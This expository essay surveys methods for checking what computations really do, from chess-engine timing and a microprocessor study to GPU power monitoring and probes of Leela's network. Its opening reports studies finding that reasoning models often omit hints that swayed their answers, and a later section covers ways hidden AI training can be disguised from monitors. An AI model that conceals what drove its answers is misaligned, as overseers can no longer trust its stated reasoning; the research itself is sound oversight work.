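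Reasoning models write out a long chain of thought before they answer, so this text can influence the answer, but it can still omit other things that influenced it. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested for such omissions in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favours one of the options, and selected cases where the hint changed the model's answer to the one it suggested. Since the hint had evidently affected these answers, an accurate account should mention it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 39%. This test needs no access to a model's activations, but it can only detect that something is missing from the account.

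*Reasoning Theater* (2026), by Siddharth Boppana, Annabel Ma and colleagues, compares a model's written reasoning directly with its activations. They trained probes to predict the model's final answer from its activations while it was still writing, and had a separate monitor try to predict it from the text alone. On easier questions, which mostly required recalling a fact, the probes could identify the answer long before the monitor could, while the text still read as though the answer were undecided. On difficult science questions, the text matched the activations more closely. Passages where the model reconsidered or changed course appeared almost only in responses where the probes showed a large shift.

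How closely the text matched the computation thus depended on the question, and a model's stated reasoning may be accurate on hard problems but not on easy ones. Boppana and colleagues also tried stopping the models once a probe predicted the answer with high confidence. This saved up to 80% of the tokens on the easier questions and 30% on the difficult ones, with similar accuracy, which means that much of the remaining text was not needed to reach the answer.

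## Timing, power and transistor measurements

Testers can measure running times, voltages and currents with their own equipment, whereas they rely on the system under test for a node count or a written explanation. The measurements can be very hard to interpret, as two researchers showed when they recorded every transistor in a simulated processor and applied the standard methods of brain research to the data.

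### A processor studied like a brain

Neuroscientists have few ways to check their methods, because nobody knows the correct explanation of how a brain works. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) therefore tried the methods on a machine that engineers understand completely. They chose the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I computer and, in a nearly identical version, the Atari game console. Another team had already dissolved the chip's casing in acid, photographed the silicon and traced the connections among its 3,510 transistors.

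With this wiring diagram, a program can calculate the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire. Jonas and Kording simulated ten seconds each of Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. The simulation was too slow for anyone to play the games, so the data cover only the start-up.

An engineer would describe the processor as a hierarchy. The processor fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and then either changes a register (a store for one byte) or passes numbers to an arithmetic unit. The arithmetic unit contains adders made of logic gates, which are made of transistors. A successful analysis would recover at least part of this description.

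In one experiment modeled on studies of brain damage, Jonas and Kording forced each transistor permanently into its "on" state and checked whether each game still drew its first frame.

| Games that failed to start | Transistors |
|---|---|
| None | 1,565 |
| All three | 1,560 |
| Two | 200 |
| One | 186 |

(The published counts add up to 3,511, one too many.) The chip has no Donkey Kong transistors or Pitfall transistors, although the 186 transistors in the last row look specialized in this way. Suppose the damage makes an adder lose the carry from its eights column. Then 8 + 8 gives 0 instead of 16, while 8 + 4 still gives 12, so only games that need this carry during start-up will fail.

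Neuroscientists also look for *tuning*, a relation between how often a neuron fires and some feature of the world, such as brightness. Jonas and Kording counted how often each transistor switched on and compared this with the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen. A few transistors were strongly tuned. The article displays five of these, and the chip's design shows that none of the five directly controls brightness. The tuning probably arises because the colours on the screen and the processor's work both change from one stage of a game to the next.

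The correlations were no more helpful. Among 64 transistors in the first tenth of a second of Space Invaders, most pairs were almost uncorrelated, but independent switching could not account for how often many of the transistors switched together. Recordings from brains also show weak correlations between pairs and strong ones across groups. Researchers often take this combination as a clue to how neurons interact, but in the 6502 it comes from ordinary logic circuits.

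Average activity in different regions of the chip had rhythms much like those in brain recordings, but they were by-products of the computation. Jonas and Kording also tested whether past activity in one region helped to predict later activity in another, a common way to infer which brain areas influence which. The test correctly indicated that the registers affect the accumulator, the register that holds the results of arithmetic, but it missed the accumulator's effect on the other registers when the chip ran Pitfall.

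Finally, they used *dimension reduction* to summarise the activity of all 3,510 transistors as combinations of six patterns. They chose six because it gave the most easily interpreted results. When they compared the patterns with 25 known signals, one pattern followed the processor's clock, another followed the clock's opposite phase, and a third matched the signal for reading or writing memory. These matches are real, but they don't show what an instruction is or how the processor adds two numbers.

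These methods measure which activities vary together, or what stops working after damage, rather than identifying a procedure. Many different designs could produce similar results. A transistor, like a machine instruction, does different jobs at different moments, and any measurement taken over a whole game combines them.

### Searching for an adder

In *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?*, Benster calls the article controversial. One objection is that good experiments start from a hypothesis, and these analyses had none. Jonas and Kording largely accept this. They write that they could have searched for adders if they had known the processor contains them, and that damaging transistors would have been more informative if they had controlled which instructions the processor was running.

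Suppose a tester suspects that a certain wire carries the 1 from the lowest column of an adder to the next. She writes a short program that adds chosen pairs of numbers. The wire should be high when both numbers are odd and low otherwise. If she then forces the wire high, 1 + 0 should give 3, because the adder now adds an extra 2. If she forces it low, 1 + 1 should give 0. One sum that differs from these predictions would refute the hypothesis, assuming she has forced only that wire. She needs far less data than Jonas and Kording collected, because she knows in advance which voltages matter and what they should be.

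Another objection is that a processor is unlike a brain. A typical neuron has several orders of magnitude more inputs than a transistor, and brains are analogue, work far more in parallel and evolved rather than being engineered. Jonas and Kording agree that generalising from one to the other requires care, but they reply that the processor should be the easier case because it has only one kind of transistor, behaves the same way every time and lets an experimenter change any part. They therefore see little reason to expect the same methods to do better on brains. The objection hardly matters for a test of a chess engine, because the engine runs on a processor.

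### Timing a chess search

A tester comparing rival algorithms can learn a good deal by timing the machine. Suppose one person says an engine searches exhaustively, following every line that alpha-beta can't rule out, and another says it also prunes and reduces moves. Let N_d be the number of positions the engine visits in round d, v the number it visits per second, and T_d the time the round takes.

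```
T_d = N_d / v        so        T_d / T_(d−1) = N_d / N_(d−1)
```

The machine's speed cancels out of the ratio, so the tester needs neither that speed nor the engine's node counter. The ratio estimates the version of the effective branching factor that compares successive rounds.

The exhaustive engine in the table below is the slow search from the earlier example, with 35 moves per position. The selective engine's times are invented and grow by a factor of 1.6 per round.

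| Nominal depth | Exhaustive search (seconds) | Selective search (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 8 | 3.0 | 2.4 |
| 9 | 54 | 3.8 |
| 10 | 105 | 6.1 |

The exhaustive engine's times rise in alternating large and small steps, so it's best to compare rounds two apart. Over two rounds, its time grows 35-fold, and it would grow faster with poorer move ordering. The selective engine's time grows only 2.6-fold. If the tester measures 2.6-fold growth, that is strong evidence against the claim that the search is exhaustive. The only explanation consistent with the claim is the transposition table, which saves work even in an exhaustive search. The tester can measure how much it saves by running an engine known to be exhaustive, such as the stripped-down version of Fruit that found the mate in three, on the same positions with a table of the same size.

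A measured growth of 35 would be weaker evidence that the search is exhaustive, because an engine that prunes some moves but tries the rest in a poor order could produce the same figure.

The ratio is even less useful for identifying an extension rule. Suppose that at an average position the engine searches m ordinary moves, each of which uses up one ply of the remaining depth, and e extended moves, which use up none. If N(d) is the number of final positions below a position with d plies remaining, then

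```
N(d) = m × N(d−1) + e × N(d)        so        N(d) / N(d−1) = m / (1 − e)
```

This holds if e is less than 1, since otherwise the search would never end. Very different engines can have the same ratio:

| Ordinary moves, m | Extended moves, e | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 1.5 | 0.25 | 2 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 2 |

The first engine extends no moves, the second extends one in seven of the moves it searches, and the third extends one in three. The formula also leaves out the reason for each extension, so checks, recaptures and singular moves all have the same effect on the times.

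The tester could try positions where checks are more common. If e rises from 0.25 to 0.4 while the total number of moves stays at 1.75, the second engine's ratio rises from 2 to 2.25. But a check also leaves the opponent with few legal replies, which lowers the ratio, so the two effects could cancel out. Switching the extension on and off, as Marsland and Björnsson did, avoids this problem.

### What else changes the times

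The calculation assumes that the engine visits positions at the same speed in both rounds and that neither round reuses work from the other. These assumptions can fail for several reasons.

| Confounder | How it distorts the ratio | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Transposition table | Results left over from an earlier search make a round too fast. A full table loses results, so later rounds repeat work. | Clear the table before each run, then repeat with a table twice the size |
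| Processor caches | As the table fills, more of it lies outside the small, fast memory next to the processor, so later rounds run more slowly. | Use a table small enough for the cache, or measure the speed of each round |
| Clock speed | Many processors run fast for a short time and slow down when they get hot. | Fix the clock speed, or count clock cycles instead of seconds |
| Threads | Threads share results in an order that varies between runs. | Use one thread and keep it on one core |
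| Other programs | They take processor time and push the engine's data out of the cache. | Close them, repeat the run and use the median |

These effects can be large. If a processor slows from 4.0 to 3.2 GHz between two rounds, a true running-time ratio of 2 is measured as 2.5. The controls can also conflict, because a table small enough to fit in the cache fills up sooner. The tester should therefore check that her conclusion holds for more than one table size.

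She must also time each round separately. Suppose an engine takes 3 seconds to load its files and finish the early rounds, then 1, 2 and 4 seconds for the next three. It completes those three rounds after 4, 6 and 10 seconds. The ratios of successive totals are 1.5 and 1.67, although the time per round doubled.

The test still relies on the engine's output to show when each round ends. Subtracting 2 from the displayed depth, as Rybka did, doesn't affect the ratios, but omitting some of the rounds would change them.

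### Serial and parallel searches of memory

Psychologists have used timing in the same way to study procedures that nobody can read. In 1966 Saul Sternberg asked people to memorise a list of one to six digits. He then showed them another digit, and they pulled one of two levers to report whether it was in the list. Each extra digit added about 38 milliseconds to the average response time, whether the answer was yes or no.

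Sternberg had specified the competing algorithms beforehand. If people compare the test digit with one remembered digit at a time and stop when they find a match, a "yes" for a list of five takes three comparisons on average, while a "no" takes all five. Longer lists should then slow "no" answers about twice as much as "yes" answers. Because longer lists slowed both equally, Sternberg concluded that people go through the whole list one digit at a time, even after finding a match.

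The result is good evidence against the procedure that stops early. But James Townsend proved in the early 1970s that a parallel process can produce the same times as a serial one. To see how, suppose each comparison has the same chance of finishing in the next millisecond, however long it has already run.

- *Serial*: each comparison has a chance of 1/38 of finishing in any millisecond, so n comparisons in a row take 38n milliseconds on average.
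- *Parallel*: all n comparisons start together and share a fixed capacity, so each has a chance of 1/(38n). Together their chances add up to 1/38, and the first one finishes after 38 milliseconds on average. The remaining comparisons then share the whole capacity, so the next one takes another 38 milliseconds, and so on up to 38n.

The two processes predict the same spread of times as well as the same average, so measuring more responses can't separate them.

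Timing can still rule out some parallel processes. If the comparisons didn't share capacity, six of them would take 38 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5 + 1/6), or 93 milliseconds, instead of 228. Response times would then level off as lists got longer, but Sternberg's rose in a straight line.

Townsend and Nozawa described a stronger test in 1995, in which the experimenter slows two processes separately. Suppose each process normally takes 100 milliseconds and a harder item adds 50. If the processes run in series, the total time rises from 200 to 250 with one hard item and to 300 with two. If they run in parallel and both must finish, the total rises from 100 to 150 with one hard item and is still 150 with two. This test also needs a bridging assumption, that slowing one process doesn't change the speed of the other. The assumption fails if the two processes share a fixed capacity.

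A chess tester could face the same ambiguity, because one fast core can finish a search in the same time as four slow ones. She can resolve it by measuring which cores are busy.

### Reading steps from a power trace

A chip's power draw varies with what it is doing, so a recording of it can contain information about individual steps as well as their total duration. The textbook case comes from cryptography, where programs raise large numbers to large powers. A program can calculate x⁹ by starting with x and multiplying by x eight times, but it is quicker to square three times, which gives x², x⁴ and x⁸, and then multiply by x once.

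On some chips, squaring and multiplying leave visibly different patterns in the power trace. If the program uses its squaring routine to compute x times x, the slower method produces one squaring followed by seven multiplications. The quicker method produces three squarings followed by one multiplication. An observer could use the trace to tell the methods apart even if the slower one ran on a faster chip and finished at the same time. Paul Kocher and colleagues showed in the late 1990s that such patterns can reveal secret keys, because the order of the steps may depend on the key. Designers can prevent this by using the same steps for every key.

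The tester needs to know what each operation looks like on the chip she is measuring. If both operations use the same circuit in the same way, their patterns may be indistinguishable. She has only one signal to read, compared with the thousands in the 6502 study, but it is enough if she can tell the operations apart, because the rival procedures would produce different sequences of them.

### Checking what an AI developer's chips computed

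Governments that wanted to limit the training of powerful AI models would need a similar test on a larger scale. A developer might claim that its GPUs, the graphics processors that run most AI systems, were only running finished models (*inference*). An inspector would want to know whether the GPUs had been training a new model, and how much computation they had done.

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) sets out an early, detailed plan for such checks. Firmware, the software built into a chip, would save a copy of part of the network's weights at random times and store a digital fingerprint of the copy that inspectors could read later. The developer would keep a record of the data, settings and intermediate weights of each training run. Inspectors could then test whether the recorded run would have produced the saved weights. Governments would also track chip sales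 so that developers couldn't hide some of their chips.

Inspectors would need to examine only a sample. Shavit considers a training run of 9.9 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, which would take 314 Nvidia H100 chips a year. Suppose the developer owns 100,000 of these chips, and each saves its weights every ten days on average.

```
share of the chips used in the run:                    314 / 100,000 = 0.314%
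chance that such a chip saved weights in 30 days:      1 − e^(−3)    = 95%
chance that one inspection finds evidence:             0.314% × 95%  = 0.298%
inspections a year for a 90% chance of finding some:   ln 0.1 / ln(1 − 0.00298) ≈ 771
```

He estimated that about 232 inspectors could detect a run of this size in a world with ten million faster chips. The International Atomic Energy Agency had 280 active inspectors in 2021.

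Chips that train neural networks also do other work, such as climate modelling, and Shavit wrote that there was no straightforward way to determine whether a chip was training one. Some chips would therefore have to be exempt from the logging, which left a gap in the plan.

### Telling training from inference

Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, trained a classifier to recognise ML training from nine readings that Nvidia's GPUs already provide, including power, temperature and memory use. They recorded the readings once a second during 1,404 runs on nine types of GPU. The classifier was right 98.2% of the time, but its accuracy was between 43% and 87% on the most difficult disguised workloads, which were of kinds that were not in its training data.

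Its false-positive rate was about 3%, so a single check of 10,000 GPUs all doing permitted work would wrongly flag about 300 of them. A classifier trained on one type of data-centre GPU reached over 90% accuracy on another, but classifiers trained on consumer cards often fell below 50% on data-centre ones. The readings also pass through software that the operator may control, so Rahman and Tajdari assume that some future hardware will stop operators from altering the readings.

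In *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, Saleh K. (2026) looked for evidence that would not depend on this assumption. Changes in how long small test computations take, and in how long they wait for memory, can show that other work is occupying the GPU. An inspector needs more evidence than this to identify training.

In 2025 Baker and colleagues proposed measuring from outside the chip, for example with a power-supply meter that the operator's software can't alter. Gargiulo and Kulp tried this in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026), using a current probe around the supply cables of a single Nvidia H200. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for language models absent from its training data.

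The most useful sign of training was a brief drop in power during the weight update. Training runs an input forward through the network, as inference does, but then also works backward through it and updates the weights. During the update, the chip spends much of its time moving data in and out of memory, so it draws less power.

Gargiulo and Kulp also tested four ways of disguising training. For each disguise, they used a classifier trained on the other three. It caught at least 99% of cases for three of the disguises, but only 48–88% for the fourth. When they added a rule to detect the power drop during an update, they caught at least 98% of cases for the fourth. As in the search for an adder, knowing which step to look for helped more than general patterns did.

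The method doesn't yet transfer reliably. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) applied two of the earlier study's published classifiers to new recordings from the same type of GPU. The one trained to resist disguises labelled every recording of a language model processing its prompt as training, although prompt processing is a normal part of inference. The original classifier made that mistake only 2.4% of the time but missed one kind of hidden training altogether. The two studies used different models and measurement settings, so this isn't an exact replication.

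### Checking a declaration

Kimpson tried a method that needs no examples of hidden training. The operator declares every kind of work that a GPU will do, and the inspector records the GPU's current during each one. A monitor then raises an alarm when the current stops resembling those recordings. In the tests, the declared work was reading prompts, generating text and idling. Over a day, the monitor detected all 188 complete episodes of training mixed with inference, usually within a few seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, most of it idling. The tests used one GPU and a model of 168 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards.

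An alarm means the GPU did something undeclared, but not necessarily training. The monitor was in alarm 99.8% of the time when the GPU ran ordinary non-AI calculations. It also flagged a run that did the computations for training but discarded every update, so an alarm doesn't show that anyone has produced a trained model.

A monitor that raises no alarms may also be faulty. The monitor uses some of its recordings to learn what declared work looks like and others to set the alarm threshold. When Kimpson included idling only in the second group, it looked abnormal and raised the threshold so far that the monitor missed all 188 episodes. Like the working version, the faulty monitor raised no alarms on declared inference. An inspector can expose this fault by running known training as a test. The working monitor flagged all of it, and the faulty one flagged 0.17%. A monitor that passes this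 test can still miss less obvious kinds of training.

### How much computation a power meter can rule out

A claim about the amount of computation is harder to check. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026), Kimpson, Baker and Graham write the power of a chip as

```
P = r × F + P₀
```

where F is the number of operations per second, r is the energy per operation, and P₀ is the power that the chip uses for everything else. A meter measures only P. The same reading could come from a few expensive operations or many cheap ones. On an Nvidia A100, r ranged from 0.786 to 19.5 trillionths of a joule, depending mainly on the number format. One joule could therefore pay for 51 billion operations or 1.3 trillion.

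Suppose the inspector knows the declared work and has confirmed its number format. For the format in the study, r still ranged from 1.10 to 2.19, depending mostly on the numbers being multiplied. If r for the declared work were actually 1.10, the inspector would still have to allow for 2.19, a margin of 1.09 per declared operation. The lowest r for hidden operations is 0.51, so each declared operation could hide about two others. Uncertainty about P₀ allows some more.

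Hidden work also needs time on the chip. In the worst case, the declared work takes up 42% of the chip's capacity. Hidden operations can use a format that runs twice as fast, so the remaining 58% is enough for hidden work equal to 1.16 times the chip's full capacity. At that point, the energy and time limits are the same.

The 1.16 figure is an upper bound that assumes every uncertain quantity takes its least favourable value at once. Kimpson and colleagues also compared real runs that used the same total energy. One run contained extra computation equal to 0.41 of the chip's capacity, which the meter could not have detected. The true worst case for this test therefore lies between 0.41 and 1.16.

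The bound falls to 0.059 if the inspector can rerun the declared work at a known clock speed, knows the chip has not been sitting cold, and can assume that hidden work uses at least as much energy per operation as the two measured network configurations. No method for independently establishing the clock speed is ready for use. The measurements also came from the A100's internal energy counter, and an external meter would add uncertainty.

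The evidence is weaker for a whole data centre. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), 10,000 H100 chips draw about 10 megawatts, which an electricity company would notice but couldn't distinguish from other large users by size alone. Changes in power draw over time may be more informative, because training repeats the same steps at regular intervals. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) developed a detector that follows this rhythm even when it drifts. They tested it on power traces generated by a mathematical model, so how well their results apply to a real data centre depends on how closely the model matches one.

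## Probes and interventions in a chess-playing neural network

Researchers can study how a neural network chooses a chess move by examining its activations, the numbers that its layers pass on. They can read every activation exactly and change any of them. A power meter may show whether a chip is training a network or running one, but it can't show how the network chooses a move. Three studies have used activations to examine the network inside Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess engine usually called Leela.

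### The network and the search around it

Given a position, Leela's network produces two outputs. The *policy* is a probability for each legal move, and the *value* gives the chances of a win, a draw and a loss. A hand-written program uses both in a *Monte Carlo tree search*. (The name comes from older programs that judged positions by playing random games to the end.)

The search adds one position at a time to its tree. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, give the rule it follows. At each step, it takes the move with the highest total of

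```
average value so far  +  c × policy × √(visits to all moves) / (1 + visits to this move)
```

until it reaches a position that the network hasn't evaluated. The network evaluates it, and the search adds the result, the chance of a win minus the chance of a loss, to the averages of all the moves on the path. It reverses the sign at each ply, because a good position for one player is bad for the other. When the search ends, Leela plays the most visited move. In this invented example, c is 1.5 and the search has made 16 visits:

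| Move | Policy | Visits | Average value | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet move | 0.8 | 13 | 0.10 | 0.10 + 0.34 = 0.44 |
| Sacrifice | 0.2 | 3 | 0.30 | 0.30 + 0.30 = 0.60 |

The search visits the sacrifice next, although the policy assigns a much higher probability to the quiet move. If the sacrifice keeps its higher value, it will eventually receive more visits than the quiet move, and Leela will play it.

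The claim that Leela searches is true of the whole engine, as anyone can confirm by reading the code. But when a user limits the search to a single position, the network plays alone and Leela makes the policy's top move. A bot that used a slightly smaller Leela network without search reached ratings above 2600 on Lichess, far above most amateurs. The network has no code that generates moves or compares lines of play, so the claim that the network itself looks ahead needs evidence from its activations.

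### What look-ahead predicts

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the claim with a puzzle. White moves a knight to g6, a black pawn takes it, and a white rook moves to h4, giving checkmate. The paper counts each player's turn as a move, so the rook move is the third.

A network that only recognises patterns might choose the knight move because similar sacrifices worked in its training games. Its activations needn't contain any information about where the rook will go. A network that looks ahead must contain information about the rook move and use it to choose the knight move, so damaging that information should make the knight move less likely.

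Damaging the information about h4 could also disrupt a network that only recognizes patterns, because a pattern could include a rook that is able to reach h4. A positive result can rule out the simplest kind of pattern recognition, but it doesn't show that the network works through the moves in order.

The test also needs a bridging assumption about where the network stores information. Leela's network has 15 layers, and each layer keeps a list of 768 numbers for each of the 64 squares. At the end, the network scores a move using only the lists for the square the piece leaves and the square it lands on. Jenner and colleagues guessed that the network also stores information about later moves in the lists for the squares those moves involve. If that guess had been wrong, their tests could have failed even if the network did look ahead.

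### Testing the third move

Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with one winning line. They kept those in which Leela's network gave each of the solver's moves a probability of at least 50% and a much smaller network gave each at most 10%. The smaller network also had to give the opponent's reply at least 50%, so that there was a single line to look for. (Both later studies report the smaller network's thresholds as 5% for the solver's moves and 70% for the reply.) About 22,500 puzzles remained, or 2.5%. In 83% of them, the first two moves land on the same square, often because the solver sacrifices a piece and the opponent takes it. The results describe difficult tactical positions and may not hold for ordinary ones.

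For each puzzle, the researchers altered the position by adding or removing a pawn or moving another piece. They chose alterations that spoiled the solution for Leela's network but barely changed the small network's output, to exclude those that any simple rule could detect. Then they ran Leela's network on the original position and replaced the numbers for one square in one layer with those from the altered position. This is activation patching, the interchange intervention described earlier.

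They measured the effect in *log odds*, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the probability of the correct move. Patching the third move's landing square in layer 10 lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Patching the most influential other square in each puzzle, excluding the altered square and the first move's landing square, lowered the log odds by 0.55 on average, enough to reduce 50% to 37%.

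The most important square also changed from layer to layer. In the example, the altered square h6 mattered most in the early layers, then h4, where the rook lands, and finally g6, where the knight lands. This order is expected if the network computes the consequences of the rook move and then uses them to score the knight move. The opponent's reply had no comparable effect, perhaps because it is obvious in most of these puzzles.

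Next, the researchers looked for how information travels from h4 to g6. Information passes between squares through *attention heads*. For every pair of squares, a head calculates a weight that controls how much one square receives from the other, which makes 64 × 64 = 4,096 weights per head. When the researchers patched the network's 360 heads one by one, head 12 in layer 12 stood out, so they set to zero the single weight in it that carries information from the third move's landing square to the first move's.

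In more than 10% of the puzzles, cutting this link lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 18%. That is a remarkable effect for one of about 1.5 million attention weights, although the effect was smaller in most puzzles. Setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero together had a much smaller effect than cutting the link, except in puzzles where the first two moves landed on different squares. In those puzzles, the other weights mattered more.

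Some heads also connect squares that a particular piece could move between. The researchers found 22 such heads for knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks by inspection. If the third move was a rook move, they stopped the rook heads from passing information from the rook's landing square to any square except the one it came from. This should hide what the rook would do after landing. In 60% of the puzzles with more than three moves, the log odds fell by at least 1.5. Doing the same in heads for other pieces, or with a random square, had little effect.

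### What a probe shows

Jenner and colleagues also trained a probe, a small model that reads a given piece of information from the activations. Theirs predicts where the third move will land from the numbers for each square, h(y), and the numbers for the first move's landing square, h(first):

```
score of square y = (U · h(y)) · (V · h(first))
```

U and V are tables of weights that the researchers adjusted while training the probe, which picks the square with the highest score. When applied after layer 12, the probe was right 92% of the time on puzzles outside its training set. The same kind of probe was right only 15% of the time on a copy of the network with random weights.

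A probe can score highly because the network has worked out the answer, or because the probe has learned to work it out from the position. John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a way to tell which in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). They studied probes that read grammatical information, such as whether a word is a noun, from language models. In a *control task*, the experimenter gives each word a random label and trains the same kind of probe to predict it. The labels are arbitrary, so the language model can't have learned them, and any success comes from the probe's ability to memorise them. A probe is *selective* if it does much better on the real task than on the control task.

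An experimenter could assign a random square to each combination of piece and landing square, then train the chess probe to predict it. Six kinds of piece and 64 squares give up to 384 combinations to memorise. If the probe reached 85% on this task, its 92% on the real one would be much less impressive. U and V have 49,152 weights in total, so some memorisation is possible, although the probe can combine the activations only in a very simple way.

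Jenner and colleagues took the form of their probe from Hewitt and Liang, but their baseline was a probe on a random network instead of a control task. The comparison shows that training the chess network made the third move much easier to read from its activations. It doesn't measure how much a probe could memorise from those activations, which might make memorising easier than a random network's do. The test on new puzzles makes memorisation alone unlikely, but a probe could still learn a general rule of its own.

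The patching results matter because even a selective probe doesn't show that the network uses the information. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found that probes could read the landing squares of the opponent's moves with high accuracy, but patching those squares had little direct effect on Leela's choice. The network may use this information indirectly or not at all.

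### Longer lines and alternative moves

Cruz extended the patching and probing to longer puzzles, including about 2,200 with seven moves, four by the solver and three by the opponent. Patching the fifth move's landing square had a clear effect in many of these, but patching the seventh's had only a small effect. A probe predicted the seventh move's square only slightly better than the same probe did on a random network. Cruz concludes that the seventh move is close to the limit of how far ahead the network looks.

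How much a later move matters depends heavily on the position. Cruz sorted the puzzles by which moves land on the same square. The third move's square had the largest effect when the opponent captured the piece the solver had just moved and the third move landed elsewhere. It had the smallest effect when the third move landed on the square the opponent had just moved to. The order was the same for the fifth move, which suggests that the network uses a similar mechanism at different points in a line.

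The attention heads' effects also varied by puzzle. Head 12 in layer 12 mattered most in puzzles of the first kind, and it mattered more in lines that led to mate. Head 17 in the same layer was more active in lines that did not. When all three moves landed on different squares, no single head had a strong effect. A plain fixed-depth search would treat all these positions alike, although a search with extensions would not.

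Cruz also asked whether the network considers more than one line. Testing this required positions in which the network gave each of two first moves a probability of at least 30% and was confident about how both lines would continue. Only 609 of about four million puzzles met all the conditions. Patching the third move's square in one line often made the first move of the other line more likely.

This is good evidence that information about both lines affects the choice. It's weaker evidence that the network compares them, because the probabilities of all legal moves must add up to 100%. If damage to one line makes its first move less likely, the other moves automatically become more likely, even if the network scores each move separately. Cruz acknowledges that the experiments can't settle whether the network is planning or matching sophisticated patterns.

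### Solutions that disappear

In the revised version of their paper, Sandmann and colleagues report thousands of positions where the network apparently finds a winning move but doesn't play it. Look-ahead would seem to imply that it would play such a move.

The *logit lens* reads the network's preferred moves after each layer by switching off what all later layers would add and sending the result to the normal policy output. In games between these partial networks and the complete one, the version that stopped after the first layer had a rating of 609, the version that stopped one layer before the end had 1,670, and the complete network had 2,268.

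The researchers then filtered the Lichess puzzles as before, but kept those in which the correct first move ranked first after some intermediate layer but not in the final output. They also required the complete network to give each of the solver's later moves a probability above 50% once the earlier moves had been played. They found 8,648 of these *forgotten* puzzles, compared with 23,601 that the network solved.

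In one of them, Black can sacrifice the queen by taking on b1 with check. White recaptures, and a black rook gives mate on a1. The network slightly prefers to advance a pawn to b5:

| | Queen takes on b1 | Pawn to b5 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability after the first layer | 62.9% | 0.3% |
| Probability one layer before the end | 57.0% | 8.9% |
| Probability in the final output | 36.0% | 36.1% |
| Network's estimated chance of winning after the move | 99.3% | 0.2% |

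The last row comes from running the network again on the position after each move. In that row, as in 97.0% of the forgotten puzzles, the network rates the position after the correct move higher than the position after the move it chose.

A correct move in an intermediate layer doesn't prove that the network calculated anything. The queen capture already had 62.9% after the first layer, probably because early layers tend to favour captures. Sandmann and colleagues therefore repeated all three of Jenner's main tests on the forgotten puzzles:

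- *Patching*: the third move's landing square again had an unusually large effect in the middle and later layers. In 85.9% of the puzzles tested, the effect exceeded a threshold that patching a random square exceeds only 5% of the time.
- *Cutting the link*: removing the same single weight in head 12 of layer 12 lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles. In 61.6% it had a larger effect than removing the other 4,095 together.
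- *Probe*: it predicted the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on the solved puzzles.

The causal effects were somewhat smaller than on solved puzzles, partly because the correct move starts with a lower probability. These effects show that look-ahead is present in most forgotten puzzles, but not that it produced the intermediate solution. To test whether it did, the researchers took 2,068 puzzles where look-ahead was present and the correct move still ranked first one layer before the end. Cutting the link removed the move from first place in 29.9% of them, compared with 9.8% when they cut the head's other 4,095 weights instead. When they cut both the link and the corresponding one in a second head, the figure rose to 44.4%. The 29.9% and 44.4% figures are lower bounds on how often the solution depended on look-ahead, because the information may take other routes. In the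 remaining puzzles, however, a simpler rule might have been enough to find the move.

### A preference for safe play

Of the forgotten solutions, 87.3% involve a sacrifice, and in 68.3% of the puzzles the network plays a quiet move instead. Just before the last layer's final step, 63.4% of the solutions are still ranked first, so most of the change happens in that step. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the network had learned a general preference for safe moves, which is sensible in most games but wrong in these positions.

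They measured such preferences with terms from the hand-written evaluation function of Stockfish 8, including one that scores the opponent's threats. Suppose the network gives a quiet move a probability of 75% and a sacrifice 25%. If the quiet move improves the threat score by 0.4 pawns and the sacrifice worsens it by 0.2, the network's preference for reducing threats is 0.75 × 0.4 − 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.25 pawns. Across 10,000 positions from ordinary games, the late layers placed increasing weight on reducing the opponent's threats and protecting the player's own king.

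To test whether this preference causes the forgetting, the researchers calculated which change in the activations would increase it and pushed the activations the opposite way, a technique called *steering*. The best results came from reducing the weight on the opponent's threats one layer before the end. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the network solved 519 more and lost 129 that it had previously solved. On the forgotten puzzles outside that set, it recovered 71.7%. The general set is a better measure of the overall benefit because the network had already failed all the forgotten puzzles, so steering couldn't cause any losses there.

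Steering in random directions worked much less well, so the effect probably depends on the direction chosen. But the method also solved 34.4% of the general puzzles that no layer had solved before. Those puzzles had no earlier solution to restore, so the method must change the network's play more broadly. Part of the effect may be a simple preference for checks and captures, although the researchers found that this didn't fully explain it. They also say they don't know exactly how the network implements a preference for safety.

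Leela's network learns to imitate the results of a tree search during training, so the researchers ran the same search on the forgotten puzzles. On average, 93.1% of the search's visits went to the correct move. If these positions had come up in training, the network would have learned to play the solution rather than the mistake.

The search also corrects most of the mistakes during play. This is how often Leela found the correct first move in the forgotten puzzles:

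| Positions searched, at most | Complete network | Policy read one layer earlier |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 43.7% |
| 8 | 53.7% | 75.3% |
| 128 | 92.0% | 94.8% |
| 2,048 | 99.1% | 99.3% |

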